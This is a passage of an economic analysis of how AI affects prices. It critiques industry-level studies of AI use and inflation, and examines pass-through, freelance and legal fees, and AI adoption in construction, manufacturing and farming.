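Carollo and colleagues expect investment to increase further as work on many announced data centres intensifies, and they think prices may keep rising for a time because demand is outstripping production capacity. Every new data centre needs memory and electricity, so both shortages could get worse until memory factories and power plants catch up. Barbarino and colleagues also think memory prices could keep rising for as long as AI demand does, since supply responds slowly. They are less sure about software, where producer price increases slowed in April, much as they had in 2023 and 2024.

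A shortage can persist without adding to inflation if prices stay high but stop rising. The table shows what could happen in the second year if a chip price index starts at 100 and rises 26% in the first.

| AI investment in the second year | Index after two years | Change in second year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing faster than supply | 159 | +26% |
| Grows only as fast as supply | 126 | 0% |
| Drops, and the shortage ends | 100 | −21% |

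If Zandi's 0.2 points followed the same pattern, AI would add nothing to inflation in the middle case and subtract about 0.2 points in the last. That drop would come from the end of a shortage, not from higher productivity, but anyone looking only at the inflation rate could easily mistake it for the effect Warsh predicts.

If demand dropped, memory prices would probably fall fastest, because most of a chip factory's costs come before it opens, so its owner will keep it running even at low prices. Factories that chipmakers started during the boom could open after the drop and push prices lower. Software companies have less reason to reverse a price increase that customers have accepted. Electricity bills might not fall at all, since utilities have to pay for new lines and substations over decades. If a data centre closes early or never opens, the remaining customers may have to cover its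 share of those costs.

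## Comparisons of prices between industries that use more and less AI

The AI build-out has made chips and memory more expensive, but firms that use AI may still be charging less for what they sell. If AI lowers their costs and competition makes them pass on the savings, prices should rise more slowly in industries that use AI heavily than in others. Economists have published three such comparisons since late 2025. Two found slower price growth where more firms use AI, while the third found faster price growth in industries that do more of the work AI is good at.

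### Eleven industries against fifty

*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) covers 61 private US industries from 1997 to 2023. Highfill and Samuels, both economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), ranked 19 broad sectors by the share of firms that reported using AI in 2022 and called the top quarter "AI-intensive". The five AI-intensive sectors are information, real estate, professional services, company management and education, and they contain 11 of the 61 industries.

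They use a method called difference-in-differences. They calculate how much each group's average price growth changed between the periods before and after the start of 2022, then subtract one group's change from the other's. This removes the effect of anything that always makes one group's prices rise more slowly, and of anything that affected both groups equally.

| Average price growth, % a year | Before 2022 | 2022–2023 | Change |
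|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 1.20 | 2.28 | +1.08 |
| Other industries | 2.22 | 5.58 | +3.36 |
| Difference | −1.02 | −3.30 | **−2.28** |

Their regression gives the same gap of 2.28 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 0.58. They say they haven't shown that AI caused it. Price growth sped up in both groups, but by three times as much in the industries that use less AI. Even if AI caused the gap, it would have changed relative prices but not necessarily overall inflation.

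Highfill and Samuels also split each industry's price growth into changes in its input costs and changes in its total factor productivity (TFP). An industry whose input prices rise 3% while its TFP rises 1% needs to raise its prices by only 2%. The table splits the gap the same way, using two definitions of "AI-intensive". The second definition ranks sectors by AI use in 2018, which puts finance in the top group instead of education.

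| Source of the gap in price growth | AI use in 2022 | AI use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs | −1.13 | −1.52 |
| Capital costs, including profit | +0.98 | +0.50 |
| Energy, materials and services | −0.01 | −0.52 |
| TFP (the remainder) | −2.12 | −0.87 |
| **Total** | **−2.28** | **−2.41** |

*Percentage points a year, calculated from Highfill and Samuels.*

The total gap is nearly the same with the 2018 and 2022 rankings, but its sources differ. With the 2022 ranking, nearly all of the gap comes from faster productivity growth, while with the 2018 ranking most of it comes from labour costs. The productivity figures also aren't independent evidence, because statisticians who underestimate an industry's price growth overestimate its productivity growth by about the same amount.

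### Could AI have caused the gap?

Very few firms used AI in those years. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), a companion paper by the same economists, puts the share at 5.2% in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023, including firms that had only tested it. Suppose the share was 12% in the AI-intensive industries and 4% in the others. Each of those eight extra firms in every hundred would have had to reduce its annual price growth by about 28 points to produce a gap of 2.28 points. If they were three times as large as the average firm, the reduction would still have to be nearly 10 points. A reduction that large is hard to believe, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

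The method also assumes that economy-wide shocks affect both groups equally, but the shocks of 2022 and 2023 didn't. Pay for workers without a degree rose unusually fast after the pandemic, and these workers receive about 16% of revenue in the other industries but 6% in the AI-intensive ones. Their pay added 0.5 points a year to price growth in the other industries before 2022 and 1.2 points afterwards, while in the AI-intensive industries it added 0.2 points in both periods. This difference between the groups accounts for most of the labour line in the first column, and it probably reflects restaurants and warehouses competing for staff more than it reflects AI.

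The productivity comparison has a similar problem. In the companion paper, TFP growth rose by about 1.3 percentage points after 2021 in AI-intensive industries and fell by 0.9 points in the others. AI can't easily explain the slowdown in industries that used less of it.

Materials explain only 0.2 points of the gap in Highfill and Samuels's accounts, although a general rise in commodity prices affects the two groups very differently because materials account for 4% of revenue in the AI-intensive industries and 24% in the others.

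They also weight every industry equally, which is reasonable for studying how industries behave but lets a small industry with volatile prices affect the result. If one of the fifty other industries raises its prices by 50% in a year, it adds a percentage point to the group's average. The data on AI use come from 19 sectors, only five of them AI-intensive, so the standard error probably understates the true uncertainty. Some AI-intensive industries also make AI, and their prices may have risen slowly for the same reasons that computer prices used to fall.

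### Faster price rises in exposed industries

Abo-Zaid, in whose model AI can either raise or lower inflation, compared industries by their exposure to AI instead of their use of it. He scored each occupation on the importance of thinking creatively and of getting, processing and analysing information, then averaged the scores across each industry's workforce in 2019. His main comparison is between the most and least exposed fifths of 165 narrowly defined industries.

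After late 2022, annual producer price inflation was 0.72, 0.77 or 1.09 percentage points higher in the exposed industries, depending on the statistical method. The largest estimate is also the least certain. When he compared the top fifth with all other industries, the difference was 0.54 to 0.97 points. He thinks the likely cause is the cost of adopting AI, such as software, retraining and reorganisation.

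The estimates roughly double, to between 1.4 and 2.2 points, when he measures exposure with each industry's workforce in 2007. He considers this reassuring, because AI can't have influenced jobs that long ago. But data from 2007 should describe an industry's work in 2023 less accurately, which would normally shrink the estimate of a real effect. The estimates rose instead, so the score may reflect some other lasting difference between office-based industries and the rest.

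He also used his indexes of AI activity to estimate how much AI has contributed to US inflation. The broadest index gives an average of 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points a year since 2014. An index of "AI capital" gives more than a full point a year since 2007, and one version gives 3.5 points, which is more than the average inflation rate over that period. These estimates are probably so high because the index includes business software, computers, research and commercial buildings of every kind, most of which have little to do with AI.

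The confidence intervals around these averages are too narrow to be very useful. Abo-Zaid calculates them as if he knew the link between AI and inflation exactly, so they show that AI activity grew but not that it raised prices.

### Lower inflation where European firms use AI

In a paper published in *Economics Letters* in December 2025, Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski compared sectors in 24 EU countries using data on AI use in 2024. According to Swedroe's *AI and Inflation* (2026), they found that producer price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. The link was strongest in services, although manufacturers generally used AI more. They found no significant effect where few firms had adopted AI.

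The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 (European Newsroom, 2025). If the relationship is causal and holds over time, that increase would lower producer price inflation by about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But adoption is lowest in Romania, Poland and Bulgaria, where prices tend to rise faster because wages are catching up with those in western Europe. In a comparison based on a single year of AI use, that difference can easily look like an effect of AI.

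### Why the results conflict

| | Highfill and Samuels | Abo-Zaid | Borowski, Fidrmuc and Jaworski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI | Reported use, 2022 | Type of work done, 2019 | Reported use, 2024 |
| Prices | Everything an industry sells | Producer prices | Producer prices |
| Place | United States | United States | 24 EU countries |
| Period tested | 2022–2023 | From late 2022 | Around 2024 |
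| Difference in price growth where AI use or exposure is higher | −2.3 points | +0.7 to +1.1 points | −0.3 to −0.6 points per 10 points more users |

AI use and exposure can differ a lot. A law firm whose clients forbid AI is highly exposed but may barely use it, while a factory that inspects parts with AI cameras uses it heavily despite low exposure. Exposure also comes close to measuring whether people work in offices, so Abo-Zaid is partly comparing services with goods.

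That matters because goods and services prices rose at different times. Goods prices jumped first, with the supply shortages and energy shock, and then their growth slowed sharply. Services prices rose less but for longer. The invented figures below assume that AI has no effect.

| Price growth, % | Normal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Office services | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

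In 2022 and 2023, goods prices rose 3 percentage points a year faster than normal and prices for services, which use more AI, rose 2 points faster, so AI seems to have lowered inflation by 1 point. In 2023 and 2024, goods prices rose half a point a year more slowly than normal and services prices rose 1.5 points faster, so AI seems to have raised inflation by 2 points. Abo-Zaid adjusts for energy costs, suppliers' prices and each industry's earlier trend, which should remove some of this bias but probably not all.

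Both American results could therefore come largely from the inflation shock. None of the three comparisons is good evidence that AI has lowered or raised prices in the industries that use it.

### A better test

Economists could use existing data to repeat Highfill and Samuels's comparison for 2008, when oil and food prices soared and hardly any firm used AI. If prices in the same 11 industries also lagged behind prices in other industries that year, AI is a poor explanation for the gap in 2022 and 2023.

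Later data should also make any effect on prices easier to see, because more businesses now use AI. BEA (2026) has extended the industry accounts to 2024, and TechInformed reports that just over 21% of US businesses were using AI in the second quarter of 2026, about four times the share in 2022. Any effect should be largest where firms use AI most, and should begin only after they adopt it.

Economists should also compare industries with similar costs, such as accounting and architecture, and separate companies that make AI from those that only use it. Highfill and Samuels want statistics on how much each industry spends on AI, with prices adjusted for quality. These statistics would distinguish a company that runs its claims department on AI from one where a single employee occasionally uses a chatbot.

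The most convincing test would follow individual firms. For example, researchers could record what several hundred accounting firms charge for the same simple tax return before and after each one adopts AI. They would also have to compare whole towns, because a firm without AI may cut its fee to match a rival that has it. Comparing the two firms would then show no difference, even though AI had lowered both prices.

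### Who gets the saving

Even if AI lowers costs, buyers may not benefit. According to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026), Warsh has asked the Fed's new AI task force whether the gains will go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to owners of capital.

Much of the answer depends on pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices. Suppose AI lowers an accounting firm's cost of closing a set of books from $100 to $80, customers drop out steadily as the fee rises, and nobody would pay $200.

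| Who competes | Fee before | Fee after | Buyer's gain | Owner's gain per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms, all with AI | $100 | $80 | $20 | $0 |
| Four firms, all with AI | $120 | $104 | $16 | $4 |
| One firm, with AI | $150 | $140 | $10 | $10 |
| Many firms, only one with AI | $100 | $100 | $0 | $20 |

With many competitors, a firm that doesn't cut its fee loses its customers, so pass-through is 100%. A firm with no competitors also cuts its fee, because lower costs make extra customers more profitable, but the most profitable cut is only half of the saving. With *n* equal firms that each choose how much to sell, pass-through in this example is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), or 80% for four firms.

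The last row may describe much of the economy today. If most firms don't yet have AI, their costs set the market price, and an early adopter can charge the same as everyone else and keep the whole $20. Fees fall only as rivals adopt AI or the early adopter expands enough to take their customers. Even in a very competitive industry, prices could therefore start to fall long after the first productivity gains.

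Pass-through can be high even when competition is weak, because it also depends on how customers respond to prices. If a single firm loses 3% of its sales whenever it raises its fee by 1%, its most profitable fee is 1.5 times its cost. When its cost falls by $20, from $100 to $80, that fee falls by $30, from $150 to $120.

Workers can also take a share of the savings. If accountants skilled with AI are scarce and earn an extra $10 for each set of books, the firm's cost falls to $90 instead of $80, leaving half as much for buyers and owners to divide.

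Early evidence suggests that owners and workers at firms that adopt AI have both seen some gains. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of Italian firms, found that adopting AI raised productivity and profitability. Adopters also expected to raise their own prices by less than other firms expected to, so buyers may share the gains later. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements study of European firms, found that AI raised output per worker by 4% without changing employment in the short run, and that adopters paid higher wages.

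The US industry accounts suggest that more of the gains went to owners. In Highfill and Samuels's data, labour's share of revenue in AI-intensive industries fell by 0.9 percentage points a year in 2022 and 2023, while capital's share, which includes profit, rose by the same amount. In the other industries, labour's share rose slightly. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the price comparison, so it is only weak evidence.

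### Software that sets prices

AI can also change margins directly by helping firms set prices. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for US job advertisements that required AI skills and mentioned pricing. Sales, employment, assets and markups (prices relative to costs) grew faster between 2010 and 2023 at firms that posted such advertisements, and the link was stronger among larger firms.

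This is a correlation, and large, productive firms were more likely to hire for AI pricing in the first place. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of which firms use AI pricing. The Kansas City Fed notes that the firm with the most such posts was Deloitte, a consultancy, which may well have been hiring people to set its clients' prices. A firm that buys pricing software may not appear at all. AI pricing jobs were only about 3% of all pricing jobs in 2025, up from 0.12% in 2010, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*.

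Higher profits from better pricing don't always mean higher prices. Suppose a product costs $40 to make, and one customer would pay $100 for it and another $60. With a single price, the firm earns the most by charging $100 and selling only one. If AI can tell the customers apart, the firm charges them $100 and $60, its profit rises from $60 to $80, and the average price falls from $100 to $80. But if the second customer would have paid $80, the most profitable single price would have been $80. AI then lets the firm charge the first customer $20 more, and the average price rises from $80 to $90.

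Pricing software may also affect how much of a cost saving reaches customers. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulates a market where algorithms set the prices companies charge for access to AI models. In one version, the algorithms passed on only part of a fall in costs. The simulation doesn't show that the algorithms colluded or that real AI companies behave this way. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) lists the pass-through of costs to prices among the ways AI could change inflation in the short run. An algorithm that updates prices every hour could presumably pass on both cost increases and savings faster.

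### Prices for freelance work

Online freelancing should be one of the first places where AI lowers prices, because customers can easily compare offers and much of the work is writing, design or code. But most research on freelancing measures jobs and earnings rather than prices. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study in which postings for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell 21% compared with postings for more manual work, and postings for image creation fell 17%.

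*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes a study in which freelancers doing writing work exposed to AI had 2% fewer jobs a month and 5% lower monthly earnings after ChatGPT's release. These figures imply that earnings per job fell by about 3%, but some of that may be because the jobs got smaller, not because prices fell.

Some freelancers describe much larger falls. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of freelancers in Bangladesh, a former graphic designer says that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down". His community had an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. Another freelancer says clients justify offering her less by telling her they could do the work themselves with AI. A customer with a credible alternative can push the price down even if the freelancer's costs haven't changed. These few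 accounts can't show how far prices have fallen on average.

Hourly rates are a poor measure of what customers pay for a finished job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that the hourly rates clients posted on the freelance site Upwork differed by about 9% between AI-related jobs and other jobs, and by only 1.5% after adjustment. But if a designer still charges $30 an hour and finishes in two hours instead of four, the price of the design halves.

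An index of translators' fees would also miss what customers save by switching to AI. Demand for human translators has fallen, most sharply for short jobs, but their fees may not have changed much. A customer who used to pay $50 to have a letter translated and now uses a chatbot saves nearly all of that, but the index doesn't record the saving because the customer no longer pays a translator.

### Cheaper legal help and dearer law firms

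Legal fees have risen, though a simple theory in which AI makes expertise cheaper would predict a fall. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that revenue at the largest US law firms rose 13% in 2025 while the hours they billed hardly changed, so revenue per hour also rose by about 13%. All three authors work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but their figures on revenue and court cases don't depend on those tests.

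Better AI could raise the fees of expensive firms. As cheaper firms use AI to improve, clients who care most about price move their work to them. The clients who stay with the expensive firm care more about its judgment and reputation, so it can raise its fees without losing many of them. Clients may also forbid AI on their most valuable cases, so the firm would save little on that work.

A firm's average hourly fee can rise even if no firm changes its rates. Suppose a company buys 50 hours of routine work at $500 an hour and 50 hours of difficult work at $1,000 an hour from the same firm. It then moves 20 hours of the routine work to a firm that charges $250. The first firm's average rate rises 8%, from $750 to about $813, while the company's total bill falls 7%, from $75,000 to $70,000. A price index that tracked each firm's hourly rates would not change.

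Zhang and colleagues found that demand grew faster at lower-priced firms, and that firms with less revenue per lawyer report using AI more. But work was already moving to cheaper firms before generative AI arrived, and the researchers found no systematic sign that this shift was faster in the specialties where AI performs best. AI also still has trouble with complicated cases. In an October 2026 test, the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of the legal tasks.

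Zhang and colleagues' best evidence that legal help has become cheaper is that more people are representing themselves in court. Excluding cases brought by prisoners, at least one side represented itself in 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, after nearly two decades in which the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. They estimated that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The increase was especially large in several kinds of case that require a lot of drafting, which suggests that AI helped.

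Some of these people would otherwise have paid a lawyer, and others wouldn't have gone to court. Inflation-adjusted household spending on legal services has stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, so lawyers don't seem to have lost much business overall. People who represent themselves with a chatbot also get worse service than they would from a good lawyer, so the fall in cost overstates the gain.

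## Evidence from physical industries that adopt AI software

Law firms and freelancers sell cognitive work, so AI could affect most of their costs. A builder or a trucking company sells mostly physical work, but it also pays people to design, schedule, buy materials, inspect, plan maintenance and fill in forms. The larger the share of its costs that goes to this office work, the more it can save by using AI.

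No official statistic gives the share of a physical industry's costs that goes to office and professional work. A rough estimate is labour's share of costs times the fraction of pay that goes to managers, engineers and office staff, plus the share of costs spent on outside architects, lawyers and accountants.

| Industry | Labour, % of costs | Office and technical staff, % of pay | Outside professional services, % of costs | Cognitive work, % of costs |
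|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 33 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Manufacturing | 20 | 45 | 5 | 14 |
| Mining | 20 | 40 | 5 | 13 |
| Road freight | 40 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Farming | 20 | 20 | 2 | 6 |

*Illustrative estimates. The inputs are rounded assumptions, not published figures.*

The true shares could easily be a third higher or lower. For example, the method counts a site manager's walk around the building as cognitive work but not a carpenter's measuring. Even so, the shares are probably well below the 40% used earlier as an example for the whole economy.

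*AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026), an article from the US National Association of Home Builders, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics rates 45 of 47 construction occupations as having low or moderate exposure to AI. The other two, construction managers and building inspectors, have high exposure.

### What a house buyer would save

Suppose cognitive work is 15% of a builder's costs and its price halves. The builder's costs then fall 7.5%. If a house sells for $500,000 and the land cost $125,000, the builder's part of the price is $375,000, so the saving is about $28,000. If the builder passes all of it on, the buyer pays 5.6% less for the house.

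Suppliers may save money too. If materials are 40% of the builder's costs and halving the price of cognitive work makes them 7% cheaper, the builder saves another 2.8%. The house could then sell for 7.7% less.

But the landowner may get the saving instead. If planning rules allow only a few new homes in a popular town, buyers will still pay $500,000 for each one. Builders who expect lower costs will bid more for the plots, which in the first example raises the price of the land from $125,000 to about $153,000. Where builders can easily get land and permission, competition should lower the price of the house.

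### Getting more from existing equipment

Better decisions can save more than the decision-maker's pay. If better scheduling cuts a truck's empty miles from 20% to 15% of its total, each loaded mile costs about 6% less, while the dispatcher's salary might be only 2% of the company's costs.

The same is true of predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor readings to estimate when a machine will fail. Suppose a breakdown costs $50,000, a planned repair costs $10,000, and five of a factory's 100 machines would break down this year. Without the software, the breakdowns cost $250,000. If the software predicts four of them and raises six false alarms, the factory pays for ten planned repairs and one breakdown, or $150,000. With 16 false alarms, it pays $250,000 and saves nothing. A vendor that reports only the breakdowns it prevented therefore leaves out the cost of false alarms.

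Measured savings on energy and farm chemicals can be a large share of spending on that input but a small share of total costs. In 2022, engineers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane reported that an AI system controlling the cooling at two commercial sites used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controls. If cooling is 5% of a building's running costs, a 13% saving lowers those costs by about 0.65%.

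The tractor maker Deere says its camera-guided sprayers, which target weeds instead of covering the whole field, cut the use of some herbicides by nearly half in 2025. If those herbicides are 6% of a farm's costs, the farmer saves nearly 3% of total costs before paying for the equipment. This result comes from the company that develops the sprayers. An independent trial should measure the harvest as well as herbicide use, because the crop lost to missed weeds can be worth more than the herbicide saved.

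Some of the largest gains in food production may come after the harvest. Máximo Torero Cullen, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, expects AI to help small farmers time their watering, fertilizer and pest control, and to reduce spoilage through better routing and demand forecasts. If spoilage fell from 20% of a crop to 10%, 12.5% more food would reach buyers from the same fields. *Chief economists have clear ideas about where AI will boost productivity*, by Grosskurth and Di Battista, reports his prediction that the first results will come within two to five years and broader changes within five to ten. These gains are forecast, not measured, and depend on farmers getting access to good data.

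### Which physical industries use AI

Physical industries use AI much less than office-based ones. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that about 12% of manufacturers used AI in a special Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. Fewer than 10% of firms in construction, transportation and agriculture used it, compared with nearly 40% in information and professional services. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May, compared with 19.8% of all businesses.

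The figures for physical industries have probably risen since. The national rate reached 25.0% by 1 November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, reports that in late 2025 manufacturers expected their rate to rise by 5 or 6 percentage points within six months. He also warns that standard errors for individual sectors are 1 to 3 points, so small differences between sectors may be due to chance.

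Most manufacturers that use AI seem to use it in the office. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function, the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). That implies a rise from a little under 5% to about 12%. In professional services, where producing the service is itself office work, the rate rose by only 47%.

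In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 52% of firms with AI use it for sales and marketing. Production, distribution and sourcing are among the functions where firms use it least. A manufacturer that writes advertisements with AI saves some money, but this doesn't increase the output of its machines.

The Census survey leaves out farms, so its agriculture figure covers businesses such as forestry, fishing and farm services. Only about 10% of the firms contacted for the special survey responded. In October 2026, the bureau changed the question again because an executive order required it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The national rate barely moved, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

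Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of firms because large firms employ many people and are more likely to use AI. Growth rates in Allen's note imply that about 40% of manufacturing workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 25% a year earlier.

Construction surveys differ even more. In a British survey by two trade bodies, 57% of construction businesses said they were using AI more than they had a year earlier, and 22% weren't using it at all, according to Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026). The US figure of under 10% counts only firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks, and the trade bodies may have heard mostly from builders interested in technology.

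Using AI also doesn't guarantee a benefit. BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026) reports that only 8% of construction firms said they got significant value from AI in a survey by Kahua, which sells construction software. Kahua has no obvious reason to understate AI's value, though it may have reason to suggest that firms need better software.

Across all industries, US firms that don't plan to use AI most often say it doesn't apply to their business, and the second most common reason is not knowing what AI can do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Some of these firms may therefore be wrong that AI doesn't apply to them, though a three-person roofing company may be right.

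### Early losses in American factories

The best evidence on AI in physical production comes from McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories in 2021. They also used a panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms to compare each firm's performance in 2012, when hardly any of the firms used AI, with that in 2017.

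The survey, which predates ChatGPT, covered uses such as cameras that find defects, software that schedules production and systems that predict equipment failures. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used at least some AI in 2021. This is higher than the recent Census figure of 12%, partly because the factory survey covers plants instead of firms, includes questions about specific technologies and has more large plants.

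In a simple comparison, plants with more AI produced more, but they also tended to be larger and better equipped. After adjusting for size, industry, management, equipment and other software, McElheran and colleagues found that total factor productivity (TFP) was 1.33% lower at plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher. When they compared firms with their own earlier performance, they found a loss of about 2%.

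A third method gave a loss of 44%. It uses the fact that plants whose managers reported no shortage of AI skills were more likely to use AI. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had those skills, about 3% of the sample. It also assumes that plants with and without a reported shortage didn't differ in other ways that affect productivity. Several checks by McElheran and colleagues support this assumption, but no check can prove it. A typical loss of a few percent is much more plausible.

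The losses appear to be real costs, not just the unmeasured investment described by the J-curve theory. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and reduced their workforces. When a factory installs a new scheduling system, for example, managers may keep extra parts beside each machine until they trust the system not to make mistakes. Those parts tie up money and space.

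Older plants lost more productivity. Those at least 25 years old tended to drop management routines that had worked well, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these routines explains about half of the loss at older plants. Factories that make a few products in a continuous flow lost less, probably because their work is more predictable and gives the software more data to learn from.

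Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster, on average, over the next four years. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment across manufacturing fell 1.5%. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity. Firms that aimed to enter new markets had smaller initial losses, perhaps because they could spread the cost of the new systems over more sales.

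These growth figures include only firms that survived until 2021. If 90 of 100 equal-sized firms raise output 5% and the other ten close, the group's total output falls 5.5%, even though every survivor grew. McElheran and colleagues also don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long recovery took or whether the later gains made up for the early losses.

A plant whose TFP falls 1.33% has to spend about 1.3% more on each unit of output. If many factories adopt AI at once, prices could therefore rise slightly at first. Newer AI may be less disruptive, at least in the office, because a plant can use a chatbot to draft purchase orders without rearranging its production line. Software that controls the line probably still requires rearranging it.

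Plant managers most often cited cost as an obstacle to using AI (about 43%), followed by difficulty finding a use for it (28%) and lack of expertise (12%). Only about 1% cited uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. Cheaper AI should help with cost and expertise, but it won't help factories that have no use for AI.

### The slow record in building and manufacturing

Construction was becoming less productive long before AI. Output per worker has fallen about 1% a year since the mid-1960s, according to *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from the think tank American Action Forum that discusses research by Goolsbee and Syverson. At that rate, output per worker falls about 40% over fifty years.

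Faulty price statistics could exaggerate the decline in construction productivity, so Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, also used physical measures of housing output. By these measures, productivity in housebuilding had fallen or, at best, stagnated for decades. Builders had also become less efficient at turning materials into buildings.

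Goolsbee and Syverson conclude that measurement error is probably not the only cause of the decline in construction productivity. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, says it isn't a cause at all. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis sees no consensus on whether measurement problems, regulation or worse technology explain the decline. The Becker Friedman Institute calculates that if construction productivity had grown 1% a year over the past five decades, US labour productivity would now be about 10% higher.

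The other physical industries have mixed records.

| Industry | Contribution to US TFP growth, 1997–2024 |
|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | +0.169 |
| All other manufacturing | +0.050 |
| Oil and gas extraction | +0.050 |
| Farms | +0.016 |
| Trucking | 0.000 |
| Mining, except oil and gas | −0.005 |
| Construction | −0.057 |
| **Whole economy** | **+0.65** |

*Percentage points a year, from BEA. The figure for other manufacturing is the sum of its industries.*

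Oil and gas extraction contributed as much as all manufacturing outside electronics, probably because of fracking and better drilling. An industry that moves heavy material can therefore improve quickly when its methods change. Construction did worse at the end of the period, contributing −0.10 points a year from 2021 to 2024.

Nearly all of manufacturing's productivity growth from 1987 to 2009 came from computers and electronics, according to *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025). Over that period, total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.2% a year in manufacturing as a whole and 7% to 8% a year in computers and electronics. After 2009, TFP growth in computers and electronics dropped to 0.8% a year, and overall manufacturing TFP fell slightly until 2023. The rest of manufacturing, taken together, had almost no TFP growth from 1987 to 2023.

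Atalay and colleagues think the official figures miss many quality improvements. Statisticians use detailed adjustments for product features in 36 of the 273 basic categories of the consumer price index, but in only three narrow categories of the producer price index. Prices of durable goods rise 2.6 percentage points a year faster in the producer and import indexes than in the matching consumer indexes. If the consumer indexes are right, manufacturing TFP grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster from 1997 to 2023 than reported.

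Consumer prices also include shop and transport margins, which could explain part of the gap. But the gap is largest for products that improve quickly, which is what we would expect if producer prices missed quality gains. The same problem could hide benefits from AI. If a manufacturer uses AI to design a washing machine that lasts twice as long and sells it for the same price, the producer price index may not fall and measured productivity may not rise.

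### From research to physical products

Electronics also shows how research can make physical goods cheaper. Chipmakers achieved much of their productivity growth by designing chips that fit more computing into the same piece of silicon, not by scheduling their factories better. AI could help engineers find similar improvements in batteries, cement or medicines. The gain could be much larger than the cost of the research, because the improvement would apply to every unit produced.

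Drug development shows how long the steps after research can take. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating a lung disease and design a drug for that target. By around the start of 2021, after about 18 months, it had a candidate ready for further testing. In 2025 it published results from a trial with 71 patients, and a drug normally needs larger trials before approval. If research takes four years and testing and approval take eight, halving the research time brings the drug to patients only two years sooner.

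AI could save more by choosing drug candidates that are more likely to work. If testing each candidate costs $100 million and one in ten succeeds, each successful drug requires $1 billion of testing. If AI raises the success rate to one in five, that falls to $500 million, even if each trial takes just as long.

Lower research costs wouldn't necessarily lower drug prices. A company with a patent charges what insurers and governments will pay, and that depends on how well the drug works and which alternatives exist. Patients could benefit from more and better drugs before they benefit from lower prices, because prices fall mainly when patents expire or rival treatments arrive.

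New materials are delayed for a different reason, which is that someone usually has to build or refit a plant. Suppose AI finds a way to make cement for 20% less, but only in new plants, and companies replace 4% of their capacity each year. After ten years, 40% of the cement comes from new plants, and the average cost has fallen by 8%, or about 0.8% a year. Before companies start replacing plants, builders have to be sure the cement will last for decades. A better chip design can reach customers sooner if an existing factory can make it, though the factory may have no spare capacity during the AI build-out.

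### Regulation, land and small firms

Many people doubt that cheap cognitive work can overcome the limits on building. The best support for this view may be Goolsbee and Syverson's finding that states with more productive construction sectors don't gain a larger share of US construction. If anything, their share shrinks. In most industries, efficient producers gain market share from less efficient ones, which raises average productivity. Goolsbee and Syverson think something in the construction market may be blocking this process, but their comparison can't show whether it is regulation, the local nature of building or something else.

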